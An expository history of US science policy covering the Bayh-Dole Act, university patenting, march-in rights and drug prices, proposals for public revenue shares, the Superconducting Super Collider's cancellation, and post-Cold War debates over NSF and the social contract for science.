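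Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had built the Navy's nuclear fleet, told the Senate that anyone should be free to use what the government had funded. In his experience, the nuclear industry had not needed patents to develop. The legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg later set out the objection more fully in *Public Research and Private Development* (1996). The public seems to pay twice for the same invention, first through taxes and then through the higher price that a monopoly can charge. The usual defense of patents is that nobody would risk money on inventing without them, but here taxpayers had already taken that risk. The Act's supporters answered that companies still needed patents to justify the cost of turning an invention into a product.

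Eisenberg also objected to the conclusion that Congress drew from the 28,000 patents. Most of them came from research for the Defense Department, which generally let its contractors keep the patents if they wanted them. The government was therefore left largely with inventions that its contractors had turned down, and it is not surprising that other companies didn't want them either. The low licensing rate cannot show that government ownership was the obstacle, and it is weak evidence of what would have happened to a promising university invention. The argument about drugs is much stronger and does not depend on the figure.

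Congress left large companies out of the Bayh-Dole Act because many members had long opposed giving powerful businesses a monopoly on inventions that taxpayers had funded. But in 1983 President Reagan told agencies to offer large contractors the same terms, and Congress later confirmed the change. A companion law, the Stevenson-Wydler Act of 1980, added technology transfer, the work of getting inventions into use, to the duties of the government's own laboratories.

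### How the Act works

Most research universities now have a technology transfer office, which handles patents and licenses. For an invention made with federal money, the office has to follow these steps:

1. **Disclosure.** The inventor reports the invention to the university, which has two months to tell the agency that paid for the research.
2. **Election of title.** The university normally has two years to decide whether to own the invention, and another year to apply for a patent. If it declines, the agency may claim the invention. If the agency doesn't want it either, the inventor can ask for it.
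3. **Licensing.** The university may license the patent to one company or to many, and should give small businesses preference. The government keeps a free license for its own use.
4. **Royalty sharing.** The university must give the inventor a share of the royalties, though the Act does not say how much. After expenses, it must spend the rest on research or education.
5. **US manufacture.** A company with the exclusive right to use or sell the invention in the United States must agree to make the product substantially there, unless the agency waives the requirement.
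6. **March-in rights.** In some circumstances, the agency can make the owner license the invention to another company, or grant the license itself.

An agency can use its march-in rights if the owner is not taking effective steps to put the invention to practical use, or if the owner and its licensees are not meeting a health or safety need. The other two grounds are failure to meet the public-use requirements in federal regulations and breach of the rule on US manufacture.

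### One invention from grant to royalty

Suppose NIH gives a university chemist $2 million, and the chemist finds a compound that slows tumor growth. The university reports the compound, chooses to take ownership of the invention and spends $40,000 on a patent. It then grants an exclusive license to a start-up in return for 3 percent of any sales. The start-up and its investors spend $500 million on development and clinical trials. The drug reaches the market with ten years left on the patent.

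If the drug's sales are $200 million a year, the university receives $6 million a year, or $60 million over the decade. Many universities take a percentage for the technology transfer office and divide the rest among the inventor, the department and the university. If the office's share is 15 percent, which also covers the patent, $51 million remains, and the inventor, the department and the university get $17 million each. NIH receives no royalty on its $2 million, but the Treasury collects taxes from the company and the chemist, and the government can use the invention royalty-free for its own purposes.

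Few university inventions earn large sums. According to Eisenberg and Cook-Deegan, universities reported $2.5 billion in licensing revenue for 2015, less than 4 percent of their research spending, and the wealthiest universities received most of that revenue.

The inventions that earned universities the most were often ones that companies would have used without patents. Stanford and the University of California made about $255 million from the Cohen-Boyer patents on basic methods of splicing genes, and Columbia made about $800 million from the Axel patents on putting foreign genes into cells. Any competent laboratory could have used these methods as soon as it read about them. Niels Reimers, who designed the Cohen-Boyer licenses, called such patents a "tax" on later applications. The royalties paid for research and teaching, which may well be a good use of the money, but the Act's stated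 purpose was to get inventions used.

The University of California went further and sued two companies over human insulin. Its scientists had cloned the rat insulin gene, and it had obtained a patent that also claimed the human gene. The biotechnology company Genentech cloned the human gene itself, and the drug company Eli Lilly manufactured the insulin. The university lost its case against them because its patent application had described only the rat gene. If it had won, it would have collected money from a product that others had already brought to market.

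### Did the Act cause the growth in patenting?

University patenting was already growing before 1980 and grew greatly afterward. In a 2001 paper, David Mowery, Richard Nelson, Bhaven Sampat and Arvids Ziedonis examined the records of Columbia, Stanford and the University of California. Stanford and California had active licensing programs before the Act, and their biomedical inventions were already increasing in the 1970s. Columbia became a major patenter only after the Act, though its scientists had made Columbia's most lucrative invention, the Axel method, before the Act took effect. In a later review, Mowery and Sampat found that universities' share of American patents rose from less than 0.3 percent in 1963 to nearly 4 percent in 1999, and that this growth began accelerating before 1980.

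When the Bayh-Dole Act passed in 1980, molecular biology was producing inventions with obvious commercial uses, and the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium that same year. Mowery and colleagues concluded that the Act was only one of several causes of the growth in university patenting. They studied three universities, which is too few to show how the Act affected hundreds of others. The Act probably mattered more to universities that had no patent office in 1980 than to Stanford, which already had one.

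In a 1998 study, Rebecca Henderson, Adam Jaffe and Manuel Trajtenberg examined the quality of the extra patents. They compared university patents from 1965 to 1988 with a random 1 percent sample of all American patents, measuring how often later patents cited each one and how widely those citations were spread across technologies. University patents had once done clearly better on both measures, but that advantage had largely disappeared by the late 1980s. Over the same period, the number of university patents had increased about fifteenfold.

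An apparent decline in citations to university patents seemed to confirm that universities were patenting weaker inventions to make money. But the newest patents in the data had had little time to be cited. When Sampat, Mowery and Ziedonis repeated the comparison in 2003 with more years of data, most of the decline disappeared. University patents were being cited later than before, but almost as often. The evidence for a fall in quality is therefore weak.

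Norway provides a cleaner test of who should own university inventions. Until 2003, Norwegian professors owned what they invented. A reform then gave ownership to their universities, which typically kept two-thirds of the income, so the new system resembled the American one. In 2018 Hans Hvide and Benjamin Jones compared university researchers with other Norwegians whose rights had not changed. They found that the researchers' rates of starting companies and patenting both fell by about half. The quality of the new companies and patents also appeared to decline.

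The Norwegian study suggests that inventors respond strongly to their own share, and that giving them ownership might work better than government or university ownership. It does not show that Bayh-Dole reduced invention, because the United States had moved from government ownership to university ownership. The question of ownership came up again in July 2026, when the White House science office proposed sending some grants directly to scientists instead of their institutions. The Bayh-Dole Coalition (2026), which campaigns to protect the Act, warned that this could undermine the commercialization of inventions. If the Norwegian results apply in the United States, the change could instead increase commercialization, at least if the scientists also got the patents and had help finding a licensee.

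### When federal money falls

The best evidence on how funding affects commercialization comes from *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), by the economists Babina, He and colleagues. The paper links grant records from 22 American universities to tax records, patents and publications for about 18,000 people from 2001 to 2017. It identifies narrow fields in which federal funding suddenly but temporarily fell by at least 40 percent, then compares people already working in them with researchers who never experienced such a cut. The two groups' results had moved in parallel before the cuts, so the later differences probably came from the cuts.

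| Outcome for researchers in the affected fields | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Chance of founding a high-tech start-up | down by about 80% of the average rate |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | roughly doubled |
| Publications | down about 15% |
| Private funding, in fields that receive any | up 29% |
| Total research funding | down 14% |

Founding a high-tech start-up is rare, so the first figure is a large fall from a small base. The lost publications tended to be more basic and more widely cited, while other inventors seldom cited the additional patents.

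Babina and colleagues think patents increased while researchers had less money mainly because companies replaced part of the federal funding with money that came on different terms. Federal agencies usually claim no ownership of the results, but companies often require broad rights to them, which leaves researchers less to build a start-up on. When a patent went to a private company, that company was also funding the research in more than 40 percent of cases, compared with the 1.6 percent expected by chance.

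These findings support Bayh-Dole's basic rule, since federal money that leaves the patent with the university seems to produce more start-ups than industry money does. They also give reason not to judge research policy by the number of patents, which would have made the cuts seem to have made these researchers more useful.

### Patents and start-ups as the visible return

Under the postwar bargain, the public return on university research was mostly knowledge that anyone could use but that was hard to trace to a particular grant. Bayh-Dole let university presidents show Congress a list of patents, licenses and new companies, some of them in the districts of members who voted on the budget. The list made the return much easier to see, but it left out papers that anyone could read without a license.

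In its latest totals, the Bayh-Dole Coalition attributes $3.3 trillion in economic output between 1996 and 2025 to technology transfer from universities and nonprofits (Palmer 2026, *Commercialized Federal Research Has Generated Trillions, Study Finds*). Universities owned about 60 percent of patents from federally supported work in 2025, and the federal government owned 9 percent.

The coalition has an interest in large numbers, and there are good reasons to doubt this one. Its figures rely on data that institutions report about themselves. In September 2025 it had estimated the output since 1996 at nearly $2 trillion. One more year of output can't explain the increase, because the total for 2021 to 2025 in the new report is at most $577 billion, so the method or the data must have changed. Output also counts the same value more than once as goods pass from one company to another, which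 is why the contribution to gross domestic product for those five years is only half as large, at $288 billion. Most importantly, the totals don't subtract what companies would have produced if universities had published their inventions instead.

Making the return on research visible also led people to ask who received it. Royalties go to universities and inventors, and profits go to companies, so the public can appear to get nothing. Most current disputes over the Act are about the public's share.

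### March-in rights and drug prices

No agency has used its march-in rights. According to GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026), agencies have received about a dozen petitions since 1980, most of them asking for cheaper drugs or medical technologies, and have declined them all. Several concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that came partly from federally funded research at the University of California. It could cost an uninsured patient as much as $178,000 a year. In 2023 the health department refused the last of the Xtandi petitions because the drug was widely available. The department also thought the patents might expire before march-in could lower the price.

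The legal dispute is over the Act's definition of practical use, which requires that an invention's benefits be "available to the public on reasonable terms". Petitioners argue that an unaffordable price is not a reasonable term. Bayh and Dole wrote in 2002 that they had not intended the law to let the government set prices. The text can support either reading, and no court has ruled on it because no agency has used its march-in rights.

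The Biden administration tried to make the petitioners' reading easier to apply. In December 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the Act's regulations, published draft guidance that would let agencies consider price. About 91 percent of the nearly 52,000 public comments supported it, but all 52 comments from universities opposed it, because universities feared that companies and investors would avoid federally funded inventions if the government might later object to the price. By December 2025 NIST had not finished the guidance or set a date for finishing it.

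March-in would affect very few drugs, because most drugs have several patents and march-in reaches only those that came from federal funding. One study that GAO cites examined 883 drugs approved between 1985 and 2022. Sixty-eight had at least one patent that acknowledged government support, but only 18, or 2 percent of all the drugs studied, had no other patents. March-in would therefore do little about drug prices in general, even if it helped patients who need one of the 18. These figures don't fully resolve the universities' objection, though, because march-in could still reach a start-up built on a single university patent.

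On August 8, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard, which was already fighting the second Trump administration over its grants, to announce the start of a march-in process. *March-In Rights Revisited*, an analysis by the law firm Quarles, lists the alleged failures: missing deadlines to disclose inventions or elect title, ignoring the preference for American industry, and not doing enough to put inventions to use. Lutnick also threatened to take ownership of inventions for which Harvard had missed a deadline, and demanded a report within a month on all its federally funded patents. Enforcing these rules is legitimate, but it would have looked more legitimate if the department had begun by auditing many universities.

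### Should the government take a share?

In 1980 the Senate passed a version of the Bayh-Dole bill that required repayment to the government when an invention made a great deal of money, but the final law left the clause out. According to the Bayh-Dole Coalition (2025), the funding agencies asked Congress to remove it because they expected it to discourage licensing.

*Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Lutnick revived the idea in September 2025. He argued that taxpayers should get half the profit from university patents, since a private investor who paid all the costs of a business would expect a share. NIST then issued a funding notice under which it might require recipients to pay royalties or share revenue. Lutnick also said the money would pay for Social Security and end the country's $2 trillion deficits. Half of all licensing revenue universities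 reported for 2015 would be $1.25 billion, less than 0.1 percent of such a deficit.

Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, replied that the government already collects 20 times as much in taxes from university research parks as it would get from half of universities' royalties. This comparison overstates the return from the present system, because some of the companies in those parks would have paid taxes somewhere else. Ezell is still right that royalties are a small part of the public return, and a policy that reduced the number of new companies even slightly could cost the Treasury more than the policy raised.

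A more careful plan came from the science policy scholar Thomas Woodson in Issues in Science and Technology's *Is It Time to Say Bye-Bye to Bayh-Dole?*, published in the summer of 2026. Woodson thinks that the Act suited a time when the government kept out of private business, and that a government which now buys shares in companies should also share the rewards of research. The plan has three tiers:

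- A start-up pays nothing until it has recovered its initial costs, including patent fees and the cost of developing the invention.
- It then pays perhaps 5 to 10 percent of its net profits until the government has received some multiple of the original grant.
- If its annual revenue passes a high threshold, such as $500 million, it pays a larger share, such as 20 percent of profits, until the first patents expire.

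The money would go into a fund that could support research or pay dividends to taxpayers.

The plans would work differently for the cancer drug discussed earlier. This example assumes that profit, before subtracting the $500 million in development costs, is 30 percent of sales. It also assumes that the second tier takes 10 percent until the government has received three times its grant, and that the third tier then takes 20 percent of all profits.

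| Government's receipts over ten years | Drug with sales of $200 million a year | Drug with sales of $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Present law, apart from taxes | $0 | $0 |
| Lutnick's half of university royalties | $30 million | $150 million |
| Woodson's three tiers | $6 million | about $490 million |

Lutnick's share comes out of the university's income and would shrink its research budget even when a drug is only a modest success, whereas Woodson's payments come out of company profits, almost entirely from blockbusters. Woodson's plan protects most start-ups, but it takes money from the few big successes that investors rely on to cover their losses on other companies. The first tier lets a successful company recover its own costs, but not what its investors lost on companies that failed. Woodson acknowledges that critics may expect the plan to discourage private investment, and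 answers that companies would still pay nothing in the early stages.

In *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*, Joseph Allen (2026), who worked on the 1980 bill as an aide to Senator Bayh, objected to recent suggestions that the Act was out of date. He called the general idea of managing federal research like a government venture fund "profoundly bad". Nobody knows how much investment a plan like Woodson's would drive away. Congress would learn more from a trial in one agency or field than from more claims about the whole economy.

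*Mamdani Unveils New Model for Tech Transfer* (Custer, 2026) reports that New York City awarded New York University $29.2 million in October 2026 toward a laboratory for making quantum devices. In return, the city gets seats on the laboratory's executive board and a share of the revenue from new technologies. In November it promised Vanderbilt University $15.8 million for two engineering laboratories on similar terms, with the city's share covering inventions made over ten years. Several innovation experts told Custer they had never seen a city make such a deal.

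The city negotiated its share before it paid, so the universities could have refused, and nobody's existing patents lost value. It is also paying only about a tenth of the cost of the New York University laboratory, and the university is paying the rest. The federal government would find it harder to bargain this way over tens of thousands of grants, most of which will never lead to a product.

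## After the Soviet threat: Congress rewrites the case for science, 1989–1998

In the 1980s, universities could show the value of research by citing patents and new companies. High-energy physicists, who study the smallest pieces of matter by smashing particles together in huge accelerators, had much less to cite. For thirty years they had relied on the rivalry with the Soviet Union to justify their work.

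Kevles, in *The Crisis of Contemporary Science* (1995), describes how the argument worked. In 1958 a panel of physicists warned that the Soviets planned an accelerator twice as powerful as any comparable machine in the American budget. The following May, President Eisenhower announced that he would ask Congress for $100 million for a two-mile-long accelerator at Stanford. The physics had little to do with weapons, but the machine would bring prestige. It was also a kind of insurance, because if particle physics produced another surprise like the atomic bomb, the United States would know about it first.

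Physicists who argued this way did not have to promise any particular benefit. They only needed a rival who might make the discovery first. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, the research cost as much as ever, but most of the danger that had justified the spending was gone.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

In 1983 American physicists asked for the Superconducting Super Collider, which would collide two beams of protons traveling in opposite directions around a 54-mile underground ring. They hoped to find the Higgs boson, a particle theorists had predicted while trying to explain why other particles have mass. They also wanted to overtake CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. President Reagan endorsed the project in 1987, and the Energy Department later chose a site at Waxahachie, Texas.

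The collider's first advertised price was a little over $4 billion. In 1989 Congress accepted a figure of $5.9 billion, and design changes soon raised it to $8.25 billion. President Clinton then proposed to spread construction over three more years. Kevles points out in *Good-bye to the SSC* that this would have lowered the annual cost but raised the total to almost $11 billion. Some of the cost growth that critics attacked in 1993 therefore came from an attempt to reduce annual spending.

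The collider had large majorities in Congress at first (Riordan, 2016; Voteview, 1990), but they did not last.

| Date | Chamber | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | House | 331–92 to begin construction |
| May 1990 | House | 309–109 to authorize the project |
| June 1992 | House | 232–181 to end it |
| June 1993 | House | 280–150 to end it |
| September 1993 | Senate | 57–42 to keep it |
| October 1993 | House | 282–143 to end it |

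The Senate saved the collider in 1992 and tried to do so again in 1993, but after the October vote negotiators from the two chambers agreed to cancel it. Clinton signed the bill and called the decision "a serious loss" for the field, according to Deseret News' *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project* (1993). The project was about one-fifth complete and had cost about $2 billion. The $640 million in that year's budget went toward shutting it down.

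Opponents complained that other countries were not paying for the collider. The Reagan and Bush administrations had promised that a third of the money would come from outside the federal government. Texas offered $1 billion, which left $1.7 billion for foreign governments to provide, but by 1992 the only foreign pledge was $50 million of in-kind contributions from India. Riordan thinks this problem was hard to solve because Reagan had launched the project to restore American leadership, so other countries could join only as junior partners.

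Supporters also claimed practical benefits, some of them falsely. A deputy energy secretary told a congressional committee that work on the collider's magnets had made magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) possible. The Nobel laureate Nicolaas Bloembergen replied that "MRI would be alive and well today even if Fermilab had never existed", referring to the main American accelerator laboratory. Philip Anderson, another Nobel laureate, told Congress that his field, the physics of solids and other bulk matter, had produced far more useful technology per dollar.

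Anderson's field was competing for the same money, and a 1990 budget law had made the competition worse. The law capped defense and domestic spending separately and barred using savings in one to pay for the other, so the end of the Cold War could shrink the military budget without freeing money for civilian science. Physicists in other fields had good reason to think that money for the collider would come out of their own funding.

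Few members of Congress could judge the scientific arguments, a clear example of the delegation problem. One member of a House spending subcommittee told an Energy Department witness that "no one can challenge you, because we don't know a damn thing". But members could understand the price, the accounts and the number of jobs in their districts. Congress's auditors reported that the project was over budget and behind schedule, and managers struggled to explain why they had no proper system for tracking costs. At a 2001 panel discussion reported by the American Physical Society, one speaker recalled that the manager in charge of designing the superconducting magnets had no experience with magnets or very low temperatures.

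### How much the end of the Cold War explains

Senator Dave Durenberger of Minnesota said he would have kept funding the collider if the country were in a scientific contest with a superpower and the project improved national security, but "we face no such threat". Kevles argues that the end of the Cold War played a large part in the collider's cancellation because it left the project dependent on domestic political support, which was weak.

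Others barely mentioned the Cold War. *Looking Back* (1993), published in AIP's science policy bulletin FYI a week after the decisive vote, listed nine reasons for the cancellation, including the cost, the deficit, poor management and the politics of the new Congress, but not the end of the Cold War. However, the list mostly collected what people in Washington had been saying, and opponents had no need to rebut a national security argument that supporters had stopped making.

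The timing of the votes doesn't show whether the collider lost support because the Cold War ended. The House still backed it by almost three to one in May 1990, six months after the Berlin Wall fell. When the House voted against it in June 1992, the Soviet Union had dissolved, but the official cost estimate had also risen by 40 percent, budget caps were in force and the economy was weak. The larger defeat in 1993 must have had some other cause, since the Soviet Union had already dissolved before the 1992 vote. Many new members had won their seats by promising to cut spending, and 81 of the 113 freshmen who voted opposed the collider. Even without the freshmen, it would have lost by about 200 votes to fewer than 120.

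Representative Jim Slattery of Kansas, who led the final attack on the Superconducting Super Collider with Sherwood Boehlert of New York, cited a $300 billion deficit in arguing against it (AIP's FYI, *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding*, 1993). The collider's budget for the coming year was about 0.2 percent of that amount. A spokesman for the laboratory said, "We have become a symbol for cutting the budget deficit."

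The space station is a better test of whether the end of the Cold War was enough to kill a large project. It had also lost its Soviet rival and would cost more than twice as much as the collider, yet Congress kept it. The station had $8 billion in foreign commitments, the support of the aerospace industry and a reported 75,000 jobs, while most of the collider's contracts had gone to five states. Riordan argues that even a collider could have survived if physicists had built a smaller one near Fermilab, and estimates that starting a new laboratory in Texas added about $2 billion to the cost. CERN saved money by putting its Large Hadron Collider in an existing tunnel. That collider also went over budget, but it found the Higgs boson in 2012.

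The government had also abandoned an accelerator during the Cold War, when it gave up Isabelle, a partly built machine on Long Island, in 1983. But it did so on the advice of physicists who wanted the Super Collider instead, whereas in 1993 Congress canceled the Super Collider against the advice of the field's leaders. The end of the Soviet threat mattered a great deal, because that threat would probably have saved the collider despite its poor management. Cost and narrow political support explain why Congress canceled the collider and not the space station.

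### Brown, Mikulski and the 60 percent instruction

Representative George Brown of California, the Democrat who chaired the House science committee until 1995, criticized the case for science more broadly. In 1992 he wrote that scientists were quick to take credit for social progress, although the path from discovery to benefit "is neither certain nor straight". Two years later he called for "a research system that arches, bends and evolves with society's goals". The Cold War argument could justify funding a project simply because it produced good science before the Soviets did, but by Brown's standard such a project could still be a poor use of public money if it did nothing for the goals the country had chosen.

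Senator Barbara Mikulski of Maryland, also a Democrat, tried to apply a similar idea to a budget. In September 1993, the Senate subcommittee she chaired, which funded the NSF, gave the agency instructions in a report accompanying the spending bill. *The Other Shoe Drops* (1993), from AIP's FYI, printed them in full. The subcommittee wrote that at least 60 percent of the NSF's research each year "should be strategic in nature". Each part of the agency had to set measurable annual milestones so that officials could end programs that weren't working. The NSF also had to propose minimum levels of private participation in its research centers and review whether its governing board should reserve seats for industry.

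The subcommittee wanted the NSF to support research that would help American industry compete. If the NSF refused to follow its instructions, the subcommittee warned, future money should go to agencies such as NASA, the NIH or the national energy laboratories. It said an NSF that drifted away from national goals would become "nothing more than a national endowment for science".

The text left the NSF to define "strategic" but warned the agency not to hide curiosity-driven work under the new label. Senators had some reason to worry, because Pentagon managers had met the Mansfield Amendment's test of relevance largely by changing how they described their projects. The NSF's research account for the year was $1.986 billion, so the text, read strictly, would have committed about $1.2 billion to strategic work.

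Brown objected, even though he also wanted research to serve social goals. In letters quoted in AIP's *Directives for Radically Redirecting NSF*, he argued that the instructions were an attempt to change a mission that Congress had set by law. He also said they rested on a misreading of a recent commission on the agency's future, which had advised against turning NSF, the country's main supporter of basic research, into an agency for short-term applied work. Brown thought any change to the mission should go through an ordinary bill, since members neither debated nor voted on the text of a committee report.

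Brown was right about the procedure. The following month, House and Senate negotiators issued the final report on the bill, which did not mention the NSF's future. *Final Conference Report Language* (1993), from AIP's FYI, explained that the omission left the Senate's instructions standing. The instructions were not legally binding, but an agency would be unwise to ignore the people who decided its budget.

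Mikulski softened her position at a hearing in March 1994. According to *Senate Committee Considers National Science Foundation Reauthorization* (AIP's FYI, 1994), she said that many people had mistaken the instruction for a push toward applied research. She wanted more basic research on strategic goals, with industry in mind, and did not want to "hamstring" the agency. Neal Lane, the NSF's director, told her that about three-quarters of the increase he was requesting for 1995 would go to strategic areas, including climate and other global change, fast computers, advanced materials, biotechnology and science education. He added that all these areas needed basic research.

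Mikulski approved of this answer, though it was much easier to give than the one she had first requested. A share of new money did not show how the agency spent the rest of its budget, and a chemist already working on new materials could be counted as doing strategic research without changing anything in the laboratory. The pressure did not last long. Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, and some of their leaders tried to end government programs for technology and applied research while protecting basic research. *Federal Research and Development* (Knezo 2001), a study for Congress, describes both the earlier emphasis on strategic research and this reversal.

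### The scientists' counter-offers

Some scientists answered the demand for relevance by proposing a new bargain. Jane Lubchenco, a marine ecologist, made the best-known proposal in her 1997 address as president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The journal Science published it in January 1998 as *Entering the Century of the Environment: A New Social Contract for Science*. Lubchenco argued that people had changed the planet's land, air, water and wildlife so much that the environment now affected health, the economy and national security. She said that in return for public money, scientists should work on society's most urgent problems in proportion to their importance, and tell the public and policymakers what they learned, but she still considered fundamental research essential.

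Lubchenco's proposal justified science by a danger that, unlike the Soviet threat, would not end when a government fell. Lubchenco did not specify who would rank the problems or what would happen to scientists who kept studying something else, so a government could accept all her terms and still have no way to enforce them.

Roger Pielke, a scientist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, and Radford Byerly, a physicist who had been chief of staff of the House science committee, wanted to rethink how research produces benefits. In *Beyond Basic and Applied*, they traced the postwar bargain to a change in wording. Before the war, scientists had asked the government to pay for "pure science", which sounded useless. Bush called it "basic research", which suggested that everything practical was built on it. Scientists could keep pursuing knowledge for its own sake while politicians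 believed they were paying for useful results. The misunderstanding did little harm while budgets grew and the country prospered.

Pielke and Byerly also found a flaw in Bush's claim that some fraction of basic research is certain to prove useful. Even if that is true, the benefits depend on people finding the knowledge they need and using it, so more research does not necessarily bring more benefit. They wanted to ask which research would help the government meet national needs, rather than how the government should support science.

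Their example was climate change. Under the old bargain, scientists justified computer models of the climate by promising that better predictions would make policy easier. Pielke and Byerly doubted this and thought climate research might do better in the smaller role of drawing attention to possible dangers while policymakers tried out different responses. Lubchenco had offered the public more environmental science, but Pielke and Byerly, who were on the same side of the bargain, warned that this might not be what policymakers needed.

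They recommended that scientists accept change, separate the discussion from the next year's budget, collect evidence on how research helps society, and start testing the terms of a new contract. This advice was sensible, but it left out the main thing, a new model of how science produces benefits. A chart comparing the old and new contracts lists that model as "to be determined".

Elizabeth McNie later found that all the proposals for a new contract came from the scientists' side. This fits Pielke and Byerly fairly well, although Byerly had worked for Congress. They expected scientists to draft the new terms and to seek outside advice on them. Politicians were also changing the terms, but through budgets and committee reports, and they seldom called the result a contract. That helps explain why so many proposals led to so little, since scientists were offering promises about their own conduct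 to politicians who could already cut off their money.

### The Ehlers report

The fullest congressional attempt to replace Bush's report began in February 1997. Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, wrote that Bush's approach was "no longer valid" now that the Soviet Union had collapsed, and asked the science committee for a new long-range policy. Vernon Ehlers, a physicist and congressman from Michigan, led the work. It took about a year, with seven hearings, two or three staff members and a budget of $150,000.

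The result was the House Committee on Science's *Unlocking Our Future* (1998). Its main recommendations on research were conservative:

- Congress should make stable and substantial funding for basic research a high priority.
- Agencies should keep giving peer-reviewed grants to individual scientists, and consider reserving some money for unusually creative projects.
- The government should support many fields and avoid favoring one too heavily, as it seemed to be doing with health.
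- Research inside federal agencies should stick closely to each agency's mission.
- The Energy Department should let a private contractor run one of its civilian laboratories as a trial.

The committee kept Bush's three goals of security, health and prosperity, and added a fourth: helping society make good decisions, especially about the environment. It also kept more of the linear model than it seems to have noticed. Early in the report, it called the line between basic and applied research artificial, but it then organized its advice around a "well of scientific discovery" that basic research must fill and industry must draw from. Pielke and Byerly had criticized the same reservoir metaphor seven months earlier.

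Gingrich had asked for a replacement for Bush's policy, but the committee proposed "fine-tuning and rejuvenation". Ehlers explained that "substantial" funding meant an increase. Brown, by then the committee's senior Democrat, refused to sign. According to *National Science Policy Report* (AIP's FYI, 1998), he said at the release that he had hoped for something deeper and more far-reaching. He wanted much closer ties between scientists and politicians, and he wanted scientists to accept new responsibilities as their work became more important to society.

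Kevin Finneran, in *The Ehlers Report* in Issues in Science and Technology, thought this criticism accurate but a little unfair, because few people in Congress or science would assign scientists as many duties as Brown did. Finneran also excused the committee for saying little about defense and health, the two largest parts of federal research spending, since other committees controlled them. Still, the omission left a policy meant for the years after the Cold War with little to offer on military research, now that the main enemy was gone, or on medical research, which was about to receive most of the new money.

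### What happened to the money

Adjusted for inflation, federal spending on research and development stayed below its 1992 level every year until 2000, as one would expect if the bargain had been breaking down since 1989. Spending then recovered strongly, once the government began to run surpluses and Congress found ways around its own spending limits.

Knezo's figures show how unevenly the agencies fared between 1993 and 2001, after inflation.

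| Research and development budget | Change, 1993–2001 |
|---|---|
| NIH | +72% |
| NSF | +40% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | +20% |
| NASA | +2% |
| All defense research | −6% |
| Energy Department | −7% |

Another calculation in the same study puts the growth at almost 60 percent for the NIH and 35 percent for the NSF, but shows the same pattern. The fields that had depended most on the Soviet threat stagnated or shrank, while medical research, which members of Congress could defend by talking about their constituents' illnesses, did very well.

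Congress then doubled the NIH budget, from about $13.7 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003, a rise of roughly 15 percent a year. Members of both parties supported the increase without first settling any of the arguments about strategic research or a new social contract. After 2003 growth slowed sharply, and for most of the next decade the budget rose more slowly than the cost of doing research. Laboratories that had expanded during the boom had to compete for money that bought less each year.

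These budgets fit Kevles's view better than they fit a general loss of faith in science. In 1995 he argued that the partnership had changed without ending, and that scientists would now have to fight for money like any other interest group. Medical researchers had the support of patients and advocacy groups, while particle physicists had the support of Texas, Louisiana and a few allies in California.

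In *Partisan disparities in the funding of science in the United States*, Furnas, Fishman and colleagues (2025) tracked 171 federal budget accounts connected with research from 1980 to 2020. After adjusting for the size of the whole federal budget, they found that each account received about $150 million more a year when Republicans controlled the House, and about $100 million more under a Republican president. Control of the Senate made no clear difference. These findings do not support the common belief that Republicans underfunded science. In separate data on grants, the division of money among fields hardly changed with the party in power.

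The size of the effect is somewhat doubtful. An extra $150 million for each of 171 accounts would total about $26 billion a year, in a period when total science appropriations ranged from $120 billion to $225 billion in 2021 dollars. With a full set of controls, the differences were in the same direction but no longer statistically significant, and Furnas and colleagues present them as a historical pattern, not as proof that Republican control caused higher spending. Party control changed only a few times in forty years, so one unusual episode can strongly affect the results. Republicans held the House throughout the doubling of the NIH budget, and the study finds one of its strongest differences at the NIH.

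The pattern may also be out of date. In Kellogg Insight's *Which Political Party Provides More Funding for Science?* (2025), Furnas called the second Trump administration's cuts "a really strong break" with the Republican record. Furnas and Wang argued in *The Republicans Made Peace With Science* (February 2026) that the administration was hostile to science but the rest of the party was not.

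## Mode 2 and post-normal science: two accounts of a changed bargain

While Congress was asking what American science was for, scholars mostly in Europe argued that research itself had changed. The postwar bargain assumed that scientists worked in universities, found their problems within a discipline and judged one another's results. If that was no longer true, a new budget or mission for the NSF could not repair the bargain.

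Two well-known accounts of the change are Mode 2, which describes how people organize research, and post-normal science, which concerns who should judge scientific advice when a decision cannot wait for certainty.

### The Mode 2 thesis

*The New Production of Knowledge* (Gibbons, Limoges and colleagues, 1994) divided research into two kinds. In Mode 1, the familiar academic kind, a discipline such as chemistry supplies the problems, the training and the reviewers. In Mode 2, people from several disciplines and institutions work together on a practical problem, and academic peers are only some of the people who judge the work. Gibbons and colleagues expected Mode 2 to grow alongside Mode 1 without replacing it.

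*The New Production of Knowledge* explained the change partly by the success of universities, which had trained far more researchers than they could employ. The rest went to companies, government laboratories, think tanks and consultancies, where they could do competent research and judge professors' work. Faster travel and computer networks let these scattered groups work together. Companies facing foreign competition also needed more specialist knowledge than they could afford to produce alone.

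The book gives Mode 2 five attributes. One is that research begins in a "context of application", meaning that the people who want the results help define the problem from the start. Under the linear model, users become involved after the scientists have finished. RANN, the NSF's problem-centered program of the 1970s, came close to having this Mode 2 attribute.

Transdisciplinarity requires a team to develop its own methods and theories, which may not belong to any member's discipline. Putting a chemist and an economist on the same team is not enough. Nanotechnology, which the US government has funded through a national initiative since 2001, is a plausible example. It draws on physics, chemistry, biology and engineering, and *Mode 2 and its discontents*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, suggests defining the field by its Mode 2 values because it is so hard to define technically.

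Mode 2 research also takes place at many kinds of site. The European Union's Framework programmes typically pay universities, companies and institutes in several countries to work on a shared problem. These teams are temporary. Gibbons and colleagues thought Mode 2 results spread mainly when team members moved on to new problems, and less through journals.

Reflexivity, in the book's sense, means that researchers consider their work from the standpoint of everyone it may affect, and let this change what they study. The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, set aside 3 to 5 percent of its American budget for research on ethical, legal and social questions. This was a weak form of reflexivity, since the sequencing went ahead much as planned while other people studied the consequences.

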